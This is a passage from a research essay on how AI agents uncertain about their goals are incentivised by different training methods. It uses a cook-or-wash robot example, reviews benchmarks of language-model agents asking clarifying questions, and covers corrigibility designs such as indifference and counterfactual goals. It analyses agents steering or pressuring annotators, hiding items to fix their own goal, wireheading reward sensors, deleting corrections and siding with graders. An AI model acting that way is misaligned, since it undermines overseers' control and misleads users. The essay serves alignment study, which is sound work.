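The same discount can make agreement valuable to an agent that has nothing to decide. Suppose the robot has to cook for five periods whatever the goal is, so its true reward averages 5 per period, and the discount halves this while the annotators disagree. Immediate agreement would raise the robot's expected score by about 10.2, even if the annotators were all wrong. Singha simulated the annotators, so the agent had nobody to persuade, but an agent that could influence real annotators would have a reason to make them agree on any answer.

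### What the four questions predict

"Published" means researchers have drawn the main conclusion for that kind of method. "Derived" means the prediction follows from the four questions and the results in earlier sections.

| Method | Can it change its goal? | Does it lose reward while waiting? | Does it plan past the answer? | Does it value early answers in themselves? | Predicted behaviour | Basis |
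|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, single replies | No | Yes, if the request is unclear | No | No | No pressure, so it guesses or hedges | Published |
| Frozen reward model, whole conversations | No | Yes, if the request is unclear | Yes | No | Hurries to real evidence | Derived |
| Frozen reward model that rewards asking | No | Yes, if the request is unclear | Either | Yes | Hurries to real evidence and may keep asking | Derived |
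| Reward model retrained between rounds | Yes | No | No | No | No pressure | Derived |
| The same, with selection across rounds | Yes | No | Yes | No | Steers | Derived |
| Active learning before the work | No | No | Yes | No | No pressure to hurry | Derived |
| Active learning during the work | No | Yes | Yes | No | Hurries to real evidence, then stops asking | Published |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one life, allowing for the agent's influence | No | Yes | Yes | No | Hurries to real evidence | Published |
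| Inverse reinforcement learning in one life, ignoring the agent's influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Settles arbitrarily or steers | Derived |
| Assistance game | No | Yes | Yes | No | Hurries to real evidence | Published |
| Goal is what a human will say later | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Steers, settles arbitrarily or avoids learning, depending on the payoffs | Published |
| Assistance game with a recursive risk measure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the goals differ in reward | Hurries to real evidence, even with nothing to plan | Derived |
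| Later human statement with a recursive risk measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the goals differ in reward | Steers, settles arbitrarily or avoids learning | Derived |
| Assistance game with worst-case planning | No | Yes | Yes | No | Hurries to real evidence and may toss a coin as a hedge | Derived |
| Reward reduced when annotators disagree | Yes, if it can influence them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settles arbitrarily if it can, otherwise hurries to real evidence | Derived |

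Hurrying to gather real evidence can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that treats the user's wish as a hidden fact is incentivised only to make the user's data more informative. They add that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user.

### Why retraining creates less pressure than it seems to

A policy whose reward model changes between rounds has a lot of influence over its own goal. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure where the current policy generates both of the answers that people compare in each round, and those comparisons join the data for the next reward model. The policy's influence is even more direct in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), where the reward model learns from comparisons between versions of the policy.

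But in each round, training rewards the policy only for its score on the current reward model. An answer that would make the next reward model easier to score well on gets no extra reward for that. The policy may still change its future goal by accident, but training doesn't favour answers for having that effect.

This protection depends on details that a developer might change without noticing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round and raises it in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to maximise only its current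 reward and never cooperate.

Many standard algorithms behaved as intended in these tests, although Q-learning sometimes failed. Failures became common with population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favoured learners whose earlier actions had improved their own later results, even though no individual learner was supposed to look ahead. In a simulated news service, population-based training also produced recommenders that changed their users' interests sooner and by more.

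A developer could recreate the pressure by running RLHF several times and keeping the policy that scores highest on its own run's final reward model. This would favour runs whose policies had improved, but also runs whose reward models had come to give high scores easily.

A short horizon also doesn't prevent all influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters in standard RLHF judge an answer after reading it, so a single answer can score higher by flattering them or hiding information. They also describe a recommender that optimises only one step ahead and always chooses clickbait, because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust. Retraining on new feedback may not correct such influence if people have come to sincerely want what the system taught them to want.

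### When training settles the question by itself

Some procedures settle a goal even though no human or machine has a motive to settle it. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a language model's reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it, so each round trains the model to widen the gaps between the probabilities it gives to different answers.

Suppose a model gives "cook" a probability of 60% and "wash" 40%. If each update fits its target exactly and has no scaling factor, each round squares the odds. The probability of "cook" rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds, with no new information about what the owner wants. This is useful if the answer the model initially favours is usually right, as it may be for questions with a correct answer. When the question is what an owner wants but hasn't said, a slight initial bias settles the answer arbitrarily.

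*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes another procedure that favours some goals over others. To encourage exploration, its reward-learning step minimises

ℓ(r, D) − αJ*(r).

Here ℓ measures how badly reward function r fits the comparisons D, J* is the highest value any policy could achieve under r (measured against a fixed reference policy), and α sets the strength of the second term. If two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, the procedure picks the one that allows a higher score. The child who could become a banker or a doctor had the same preference. But here the policy tries answers that suit the more rewarding goal, and people's next comparisons can correct the choice if it is wrong. The procedure therefore relies on people to keep answering, and if they are slow, the optimistic guess stays in place for longer.

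### When inverse reinforcement learning misreads the evidence

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to work out what its owner already wants, but it sees only the owner's behaviour. The designer has to supply a rule for what that behaviour reveals. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn this rule from its data, because it never observes the true reward. The usual rule assumes that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, which may not be true after the agent has interfered.

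Suppose the owner is at home but too busy to answer, and the robot infers its goal from whichever job the owner starts. If the robot hides the detergent, the owner can't wash anything and cooks instead. If its inference rule ignores the missing detergent, the robot concludes that its goal is cooking. Hiding the flour would have settled the goal on washing just as quickly. If the rule doesn't allow later revision, hiding either item gives the robot a nominal 100 and the owner an average of 50, the same as if the robot had permanently set its goal by coin toss.

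A better rule would take into account that an owner without detergent would cook whether or not they preferred cooking. The robot would then learn nothing from the owner's cooking, and would have no reason to hide the detergent. Both rules use the same data, and the robot may behave identically under either until it gets a chance to interfere.

### A reward model that rewards asking

A frozen reward model can also unintentionally make an agent value early answers for their own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that people often choose something because of what it leads to. Someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still eat them for health. A standard reward-learning method assumes that people judge a clip of behaviour only by the reward in the clip, but they may also be judging the future they expect to follow.

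Marklund and colleagues prove that if people who judge in this way make unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. The agent is then rewarded for every useful step as if it were a goal. In their example, an agent must pass through a slightly unpleasant state to reach a very rewarding one that it can't visit often. After learning the wrong reward function, it stays in the unpleasant state forever. They think their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems, but they expect people's anticipation of the future to strongly affect learned rewards.

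Asking the owner a question is a useful step of this kind. People comparing clips of the robot would probably prefer one where it calls the owner to one where it guesses, because they expect calling to lead to a better dinner. A reward model that credits the call itself would lead the robot to call even if it couldn't use the answer. If every call earned more reward than an hour of cooking, the robot would keep calling and never cook.

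### What the trained model wants

The table shows which behaviour each method's objective rewards most. A trained model may not have learned that behaviour, or may pursue something else that happened to score well in training. Everitt and colleagues explicitly limit their analysis to the objective.

*AssistanceZero* describes Minecraft experiments in which two assistants had the same incentive to learn what the human wanted, but one didn't find the rewarded behaviour. That assistant was trained with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Early in training, most of its attempts to place or break a block were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best PPO version built only 7.2% of the target structure when paired with a simulated human. The assistant trained with the AssistanceZero algorithm, which predicts the goal separately from choosing actions, built about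 27%.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models pursue something other than what their developers intended. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, they trained models on synthetic documents that made the models believe the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The models' tendency to side with the grader generally rose during reinforcement learning. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86% in a version they had trained to exploit its reward.

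A model can therefore belong in a different row from the method that trained it. Suppose a model trained on a frozen reward model learns to pursue whatever its grader will approve. If it can't influence the grader, it will look for evidence about the grader, and will use the user's answer only if it helps predict the grade. If it can influence the grader, it has a reason to steer what the grader approves.

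The prediction that an agent will hurry to get real evidence is weakened least by this distinction. It requires only that the trained model pursues some goal over several steps, doesn't know what would serve that goal, and can find out. But the model will seek evidence about its own goal, which may not be the one its developers intended.

A prediction that a method creates no pressure is less reliable if it relies on the training horizon being short. Training may give a model no credit for influencing its next reward model, but a model that comes to care about what its successors do will still have a reason to influence them.

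Arbitrary settling is incentivised only under narrower conditions. A finished model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, so a coin toss can't change its goal. A coin toss can matter if the goal refers to something outside the weights, such as "follow the instructions in the task file", and the model can write to that file. A model that expects more training might also try to settle or steer its future goal through the data it produces. The table's predictions apply more directly to systems that calculate with explicit probabilities over goals each time they act, as assistance-game planners do, because these systems use the objective itself to choose their actions.

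## Do language-model agents guess when they could ask?

Most AI agents now in use are language models, which don't usually calculate explicit probabilities over goals before they act. The closest evidence of how they handle uncertainty about a goal is therefore what they do when an instruction leaves out something the user wants and they could stop to ask. They often guess, but how often depends on the model, the software that runs it and the wording of its instructions.

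### What agents do with incomplete instructions

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that agents could already do and deleted one or two pieces of information from each, such as which data to use or what counts as a "top" customer. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that could see the full instructions. The table covers two of the three sets of tasks, and a task is a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

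| Model | Tool use: attempts with a question | Tool use: success without and with the chance to ask | Code repair: attempts with a question | Code repair: success without and with the chance to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
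| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

With full instructions, these models succeeded on 87% to 100% of the tool-use tasks. Deleting parts of the instructions cut their success rates by about half, and letting them ask questions then raised the rates by 21 to 32 percentage points.

In code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked questions, yet without asking it did better than any other model. In earlier trial runs, agents could reliably work out the missing detail in 35 of the 100 tasks, so an agent that doesn't ask isn't always guessing blindly.

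Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the missing details much harder to infer. Human annotators withheld three to five pieces of information from each of 300 coding and database tasks, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. Many of the gaps appear only after the agent starts work. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" when the database contains no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers questions about the withheld information and calls all other questions irrelevant.

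GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given full information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask. On the coding tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The models asked questions about 14% to 61% of the hidden items in the database tasks and 24% to 36% in the coding tasks. An agent must get every hidden item right to pass a task, so it fails if it guesses even one wrong.

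The most recent of these studies, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. They rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing, and gave the agent five minutes for each attempt. The study included 20,160 runs, some with full instructions, and nobody replied to the agents' questions in any of them. The researchers estimated what a reply would have been worth by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions.

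In three of the harnesses, agents asked in about 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, the same five models asked in 27%. When the goal was missing, success fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, and replies would have raised it to an estimated 36.6%.

When the instructions instead left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as usual, but they broke the researchers' rules in every task they finished. Replies to their questions would have raised success from zero to only 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked about constraints. The small gain may reflect how hard such gaps are to notice, since an agent has little reason to suspect a rule that nobody has mentioned.

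### When agents ask

An answer can also come too late to be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used some of Pu and colleagues' tasks and supplied the missing information at set points in the agent's work. In the tool-use tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they were never told the goal, 78% if they were told a tenth of the way through, and only 44% if they were told halfway through. Telling them later than that made no difference.

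These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "a tenth of the way through" means the first or second action. Learning a missing input, such as which data source to use, stayed useful for longer. But agents that learned it nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never learned it. Each type of information was tested on only 5 to 28 pairings of a model and a task.

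Gulati and colleagues also ran 100 sessions per model in which agents could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues had found that the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts, respectively, on tasks from the same simulated office. The two studies used different selections of tasks, but the size of the gap suggests that we shouldn't treat a model's asking rate as fixed.

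Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These figures don't show how often it guessed, because the researchers had no record of what each user left unsaid. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

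Anthropic says in the same report that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It calls recognising and acting on uncertainty an important safety property. This guideline does not specify how much delay a question is worth, which an agent must decide when its user is slow to reply.

### How training could produce guessing

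*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how grading one reply at a time can discourage questions. In its example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the model supplies the code at once, assuming that the user wants punctuation and common words removed. In the other, it asks what the user needs.

A language model rated the first reply, which gave a wrong solution, as more helpful than the second, which asked a question. A reward for solving the task gave both replies zero, because neither had solved it. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns of the conversation and scored the result, the question scored much higher.

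Grading the whole task removes this problem but may create another. Trinh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for agents give complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses luckily scores as well as one that asks a careful question. An agent trained on similar tasks never meets a case in which asking helps. Even if some tasks have incomplete instructions, asking can't raise the score unless the training set-up includes someone who answers.

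Asking can be the better policy even when a lucky guess earns full marks. Suppose a task has two equally likely readings, and the agent gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, while asking earns 1 minus the expected loss from asking, which includes any penalty for extra turns or time and the chance that nobody replies. The agent should therefore ask unless that loss exceeds 0.5.

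Even rewards designed to encourage questions can have side effects. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards helpful questions only if the final answer is correct, and favours fewer turns. A model that asks a good question but then makes an arithmetic mistake gets no credit for the question.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a scale that favours asking more strongly. Before the last turn, an answer scores −2, a question that misses the point scores −0.8, and a question that asks for all the missing information scores 1. A model that asks on the last turn scores −2. Because even a question that misses the point scores 1.2 more than an early answer, a model trained on this scale has an incentive to keep asking until the last turn, even if no information is missing.

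*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect success in software tasks, then bases its training objectives on the results.

### Experiments that changed the reward

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The model answered questions about financial tables, and about 16% of the questions were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify a year. The simulated user answered immediately.

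The researchers added two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the correct answer. The second added 0.3 if the model asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and subtracted 0.3 if it failed to do so or asked when the question was clear.

| What the reward covers | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear | Answer score, out of 1 |
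|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and usefulness of the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and whether asking was needed | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The change in reward made the model ask for clarification about ten times as often when it needed to, but also made it ask many more needless questions. Most of the questions it received were clear, so for every 100 of them, the model trained on all three rewards would ask about 14 necessary and 22 unnecessary clarifying questions.

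In the first row, the reward for correct answers already gave the model some reason to ask, so the result doesn't show that such a reward favours guessing. A well-formed question carried no penalty, and the user's reply could often have improved the answer. But training began with a model that never asked, so there were probably few questions for the reward to reinforce. The Minecraft assistant that learned to build almost nothing failed in a similar way.

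Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* that rewarding success can also lead to too many questions. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a program that needed changing, using both vague and precise requests. Their full reward included a small bonus if all of the agent's questions were easy for the user to answer, and penalties of 0.1 or 0.5 for each harder one. With this reward, the agent went from asking questions on 50% of vague requests to asking on 100%, while still rarely asking on precise ones.

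When the researchers removed the reward for question quality, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to do extra work to answer. The remaining reward didn't penalise taking up the user's time, so the agent had no incentive to use it sparingly. Rewarding only task success raised the agent's task score from 38.6 to 56.8 but left its interaction score almost unchanged, going from 43.7 to 42.5. The full reward produced nearly the same task score, 56.3, and an interaction score of 75.6.

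Wu and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for the whole conversation, with a similar effect. After training on coding conversations, the model asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions in a separate reading test, up from 16%. Its rate of needless questions also rose, from about 10% to 28%. In a study with 201 people who used an assistant to write documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Trinh and colleagues also report that rewarding well-aimed questions improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and success rate, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on.

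These experiments show that rewards can strongly affect how often a model asks. They don't show which rewards cause commercial models to guess, because the models tested were fairly small and the researchers wrote the rewards themselves.

### Other explanations for guessing

A coding agent that guesses that its user means the 2019 figures hasn't necessarily settled its goal, since it may switch to 2018 as soon as the user corrects it. These studies record whether an agent asked before it acted, and several things could explain why it didn't ask.

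The agent may have judged that a question wasn't worth the interruption. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing how they described the user. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the user was a supervisor waiting to help and 124 when the user was a busy executive. We would expect this difference if the agent considered how much a question would disrupt the user. But the supervisor prompt also told the agent "Do not guess", and the executive prompt told it to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, so the agent may simply have been following instructions.

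The agent may also have failed to notice that it lacked information. Trinh and colleagues found that some failures came from confident false beliefs, with no sign that the agent had noticed anything missing. In others, the agent recognised its uncertainty but still made mistakes. Poor calibration, meaning that an agent's confidence doesn't match how often it is right, could explain the first kind of failure but not all of the second.

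Some models may proceed without asking out of habit. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten 500 detailed reports of software faults, and gave the full versions to a simulated user who could answer questions. The models they tested almost never asked unless the prompt encouraged it. Even when the prompt said that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 18% of the shortened reports, and Qwen 3 Coder asked none on any of them. Yet when the researchers made questions compulsory, Qwen 3 Coder obtained more information than any other model, so it was able to ask useful questions.

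The controlled studies also don't show how agents behave when a human is slow to reply, because the simulated users replied either at once or never. The models tested are older than the best ones now available, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could give an agent a task like cook-or-wash, with stated payoffs and an instruction to do whatever the owner wants. They would first ask the agent how likely it thinks each wish is, and then make four changes, one at a time:

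- They tell the agent plainly that its instructions leave the choice of job open.
- They make the owner reply faster.
- They offer to sell the agent a coin toss that names one of the two jobs at random.
- They tell the agent the owner's real wish after it has started work, while it can still switch jobs at no cost.

| Why the agent guesses | Told that the choice is open | Owner replies faster | Offered a coin toss for a price | Told the owner's wish later |
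|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs too much | Still guesses | Asks more | Declines | Switches if wrong |
| It doesn't notice the gap | Asks more | Still guesses | Declines | Switches if wrong |
| It carries on out of habit | Still guesses | Still guesses | Declines | Switches if wrong |
| It prefers to settle the question by any means | Still guesses, unless asking is quicker | Asks if that is the quickest way to settle | Buys | Carries on |

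The agent must have to give up some payoff to toss the coin, because otherwise it might toss it just to choose between two guesses. With the payoffs from the running example, an agent that wants to do what the owner wants should give up nothing to toss the coin, while one that treats the first answer as final would give up as much as 16.4 to toss it instead of waiting five periods.

The instruction also shouldn't refer to something the agent can edit, such as a settings file, because an agent that wrote the result of a coin toss there might be following the instruction exactly. If the instruction were "do what the owner wants", and the agent bought the coin after correctly saying that it reveals nothing about the owner, that would be stronger evidence that the agent prefers to settle the question by any means.

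Stated payoffs are a weak test for a language model, because a model told it will lose 4 points per period may not act as though it loses anything. Researchers could instead train small models on these payoffs, as Li and colleagues did with their rewards for asking, and then offer them the coin. None of the studies above let an agent settle its goal in a way that carried no information about the user, so they provide evidence about guessing but almost none about arbitrary settling.

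## What design changes remove the pressure, and at what cost?

If the cook-or-wash robot's learning process accepts the first answer it gets, the robot would give up as much as 16.4 to toss a coin now instead of waiting five periods for its owner's answer. If it had no coin, it would give up the same amount to hear from its owner now. Ideally, the robot would have no incentive to toss the coin but would still want to ask its owner. Some proposed design changes achieve this. Others remove both incentives, and a few leave the incentive to toss the coin as strong as before.

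### Using the answer the human would have given

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their envelope example, they tell the robot to maximise the reward function that someone would have written on the paper if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot can still write on the paper, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

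In general, the designer picks a default policy π, which the agent need not follow. For each environment μ, we work out which histories π would have produced, apply the original learning process ρ to each of them, and take the average:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. They can give it evidence about which environment it is in, but they can't change the goal that goes with that environment.

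If the robot's default policy were to compromise and leave the telephone connected, it would never toss the coin, so its first answer would always come from the owner.

| Owner wants | Coin would land on | Goal after a toss, original rule | Goal after a toss, counterfactual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | "Cook" | Cooking | Cooking |
| Cooking | "Wash" | Washing | Cooking |
| Washing | "Cook" | Cooking | Washing |
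| Washing | "Wash" | Washing | Washing |

If the robot tosses the coin anyway and it lands on "cook", the owner is still equally likely to want either job. Following the coin until the owner answers is worth 79.5, which is 4.1 less than the 83.6 from compromising. A coin with "cook" on both sides is no better. Disconnecting the telephone would leave the robot with 60 instead of 83.6, so it has a reason to keep the line open. It would still give up as much as 16.4 for an immediate answer.

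For an agent that maximises expected reward, this change removes the incentives to settle its value uncertainty arbitrarily, to steer the answer and to avoid learning it. The agent still has an incentive to get real evidence quickly, and rushing can itself be harmful.

### The price of a counterfactual goal

The default policy can be one nobody would want the agent to follow. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later gets a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Its best plan is to give everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The fix is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Following that policy would score −1 on average, because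 each check has a reward of −1 and the same action at the bar hands out drinks at random. But the robot uses the policy only to define who should have a wristband. It then judges guests by their appearance, and gives wristbands and drinks to those it believes are old enough.

A careless choice of default can ruin the method. Suppose the owner answers only if the robot calls, and the designer chooses "do nothing" as the default because it sounds safe. The owner would never have answered under that default, so the robot permanently pursues an even mixture of cooking and washing, even after the owner comes home and asks for dinner.

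The agent also has to predict what the human would have said in a world that never happened. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do this if the reward function comes from causal mechanisms that work the same way in both worlds. They see this as an advantage over assistance games, in which the designer has to specify how human behaviour reveals the goal, but warn that both approaches can require a lot of computation.

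The agent may also ignore what the human actually says. For example, a robot guesses that its owner wants a meal and cooks one, and the owner comes home, eats, and asks it to do the washing. If the robot had followed the default, there would have been no meal and the owner would have asked it to cook, so its goal is still to cook. Everitt and colleagues raise this as a general drawback of counterfactual learning.

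Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a variant for cases where people need real control. At the concert, staff check 1% of guests after the robot's decision and correct any wrong wristbands. The drinks reward counts only checked guests, with 1 for serving an adult and −1 for serving a minor. The robot can't influence which guests the staff check and can never rule out a check, so its best plan is to treat every guest correctly. This makes the reward depend on a real human decision, but designers must find checks that the agent can neither influence nor rule out.

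Designers of any uninfluenceable process must also settle many details before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues note that even a rule like "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent". They suggest looking for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

### Cancelling the gain from a new goal

Indifference methods leave the agent able to change its goal but cancel whatever it would gain by doing so. In the version by Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, an agent that switches from utility function u to v is scored from then on by

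v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u).

The middle term subtracts all the value the agent expects to get from its new goal, and the last term adds what it would have expected from the old one. To define "no change", Armstrong sends the signal to switch goals through a random device that almost always transmits it. The event u→u is the rare case in which the device permanently blocks the signal.

For the undecided robot, u is the even mixture of the two reward functions. By that mixture, compromising for ever is worth 60. The rule then gives these totals, all in today's values:

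| What happens | Earned before the change | Expected from the new goal | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot tosses a coin at once | 0 | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| The owner answers in period 5 | 24.6 | 59.0 | −23.6 | 60 |
| The goal never changes | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The robot gains nothing from having its goal change early, late or not at all. Nor does it gain from a change to a more rewarding goal, because the rule then subtracts more. Once the goal has changed, no action can affect either expectation, so the robot pursues v. If the owner rings in period 5 without being asked, the true value is the usual 83.6.

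Armstrong and O'Rourke work through a similar correction for the concert robot. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and judging a guest by appearance is right two times in three. Without a correction, the robot scores about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. The correction cancels the later reward for drinks. This leaves only the risk that staff will catch a mistake, which makes giving a wristband to a young-looking guest worse than refusing by 1/300, so the robot refuses. Designers can use the method without understanding the details of the reward function.

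The method also removes the robot's incentive to ask. If calling the owner reduces its reward by even 0.1, the robot won't call, and if the owner never rings unprompted, the robot compromises forever. Armstrong observes that an indifferent agent may dismantle the equipment that changes its goal if it needs the parts. Designers could add a reward for learning. With a bonus of 2 for the owner's first answer, the robot would give up as much as 2 to call, but still nothing to toss the coin. A bonus for settling the question by any means would restore the incentive to toss the coin. Armstrong accepts that such a bonus disturbs the agent's indifference but argues that designers can calculate its effect.

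Another drawback is that the agent plans as though its goal will never change. The indifferent robot therefore ignores the chance of an answer and knocks down the laundry wall, which loses 6.1 if the owner has a 20% chance of answering in each period. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says indifference requires this.

Indifference also gives the robot no reason to avoid the coin. If the coin lay in its path, the robot might toss it for some trivial benefit, and under a first-answer rule the true value would fall to 50. With a counterfactual goal, the same toss would be harmless because it changes nothing. Under indifference, the designer must compensate for every event that can change the goal. A robot compensated for the owner's answer but not for the coin values waiting at 60 and tossing at 100, so it would give up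 as much as 40 to toss, more than twice the original amount.

The correction may not last, either. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent has some reason to keep the correction. If the correction subtracts 99% of that value, the robot values an immediate toss at 61.0 and the owner's answer in period 5 at 60.6. The robot again prefers to toss immediately, but by 0.4 instead of 16.4.

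### Restricting how beliefs may change

A designer could instead forbid actions that move the agent's beliefs about its goal in a suspicious way. Armstrong proposed a principle called conservation of expected ethics. Let P(u) be the agent's current probability that u is the right goal. Then, for every action a and every u,

E[P(u | a)] = P(u).

Like unriggability, this condition concerns only averages, so a fair coin passes and a coin with "cook" on both sides fails. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes worse cases that also pass. An AI that learns from people's answers could build a machine that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. Neither machine changes the average if the AI initially considered both answers equally likely.

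The stricter version of the principle, which also covers statements that combine values with facts, does rule out the fair coin. But Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies it. One idea is to start with rough probabilities and adjust them until the equations hold, but this may not work in general. This version of the principle may also be too strict to be useful, in which case designers would have to limit the facts it covers.

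Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, turned the weaker principle into a constraint that an agent can check. Wireheading means tampering with the source of one's reward, as when a chess program makes its sensor report a win every time. Their agent treats the reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. It has two ways to predict the signal r in a state s. B(r | s) is its forecast of what the sensor will show, and C(r | s) is what its beliefs about the utility function imply. The agent may take an action only if

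B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every r, in every state that the action might lead to. A sensor stuck on "win" breaks the rule, because the agent is certain of the signal but not certain that the position is a winning one.

They prove that among permitted actions the agent's value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u, and C(u) is the agent's initial probability for u. The agent scores every outcome by its initial beliefs, so it can't gain by arranging for evidence that favours an easier goal. In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. The constrained agent usually had only states with honest sensors to choose from.

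We can apply Everitt and Hutter's constraint to a coin toss, though they don't discuss this case. Suppose the robot sends the result of a fair toss down the channel that normally carries the owner's answer. It forecasts "cook" and "wash" with probability one half each, which matches its beliefs about the owner, so the toss satisfies the constraint. At even odds, reversing the owner's real answer would satisfy it too. In the simulation, the constraint usually excluded reversed rewards, but only because the agent's initial beliefs were lopsided.

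The theorem doesn't remove the robot's reason to toss the coin, because it covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, while the robot gains by tossing first and choosing a job afterwards. Everitt and Hutter list the extension to several steps as an open problem. They also expect their agent to prefer better-informed beliefs, since tampering with a signal can't make it more informative. That preference wouldn't deter the robot, because it updates on the coin's result as if it were the owner's answer and becomes just as certain, five periods sooner.

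Armstrong and colleagues also mention a purely algebraic way to make a process unriggable. That doesn't help here, because the process with a fair coin is already unriggable.

### Judging plans by today's goal

An agent that scores all its plans by its current goal might gain nothing from adopting a new one. At time k, such an agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future states Sₜ, where Θₖ is its reward function at that time. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

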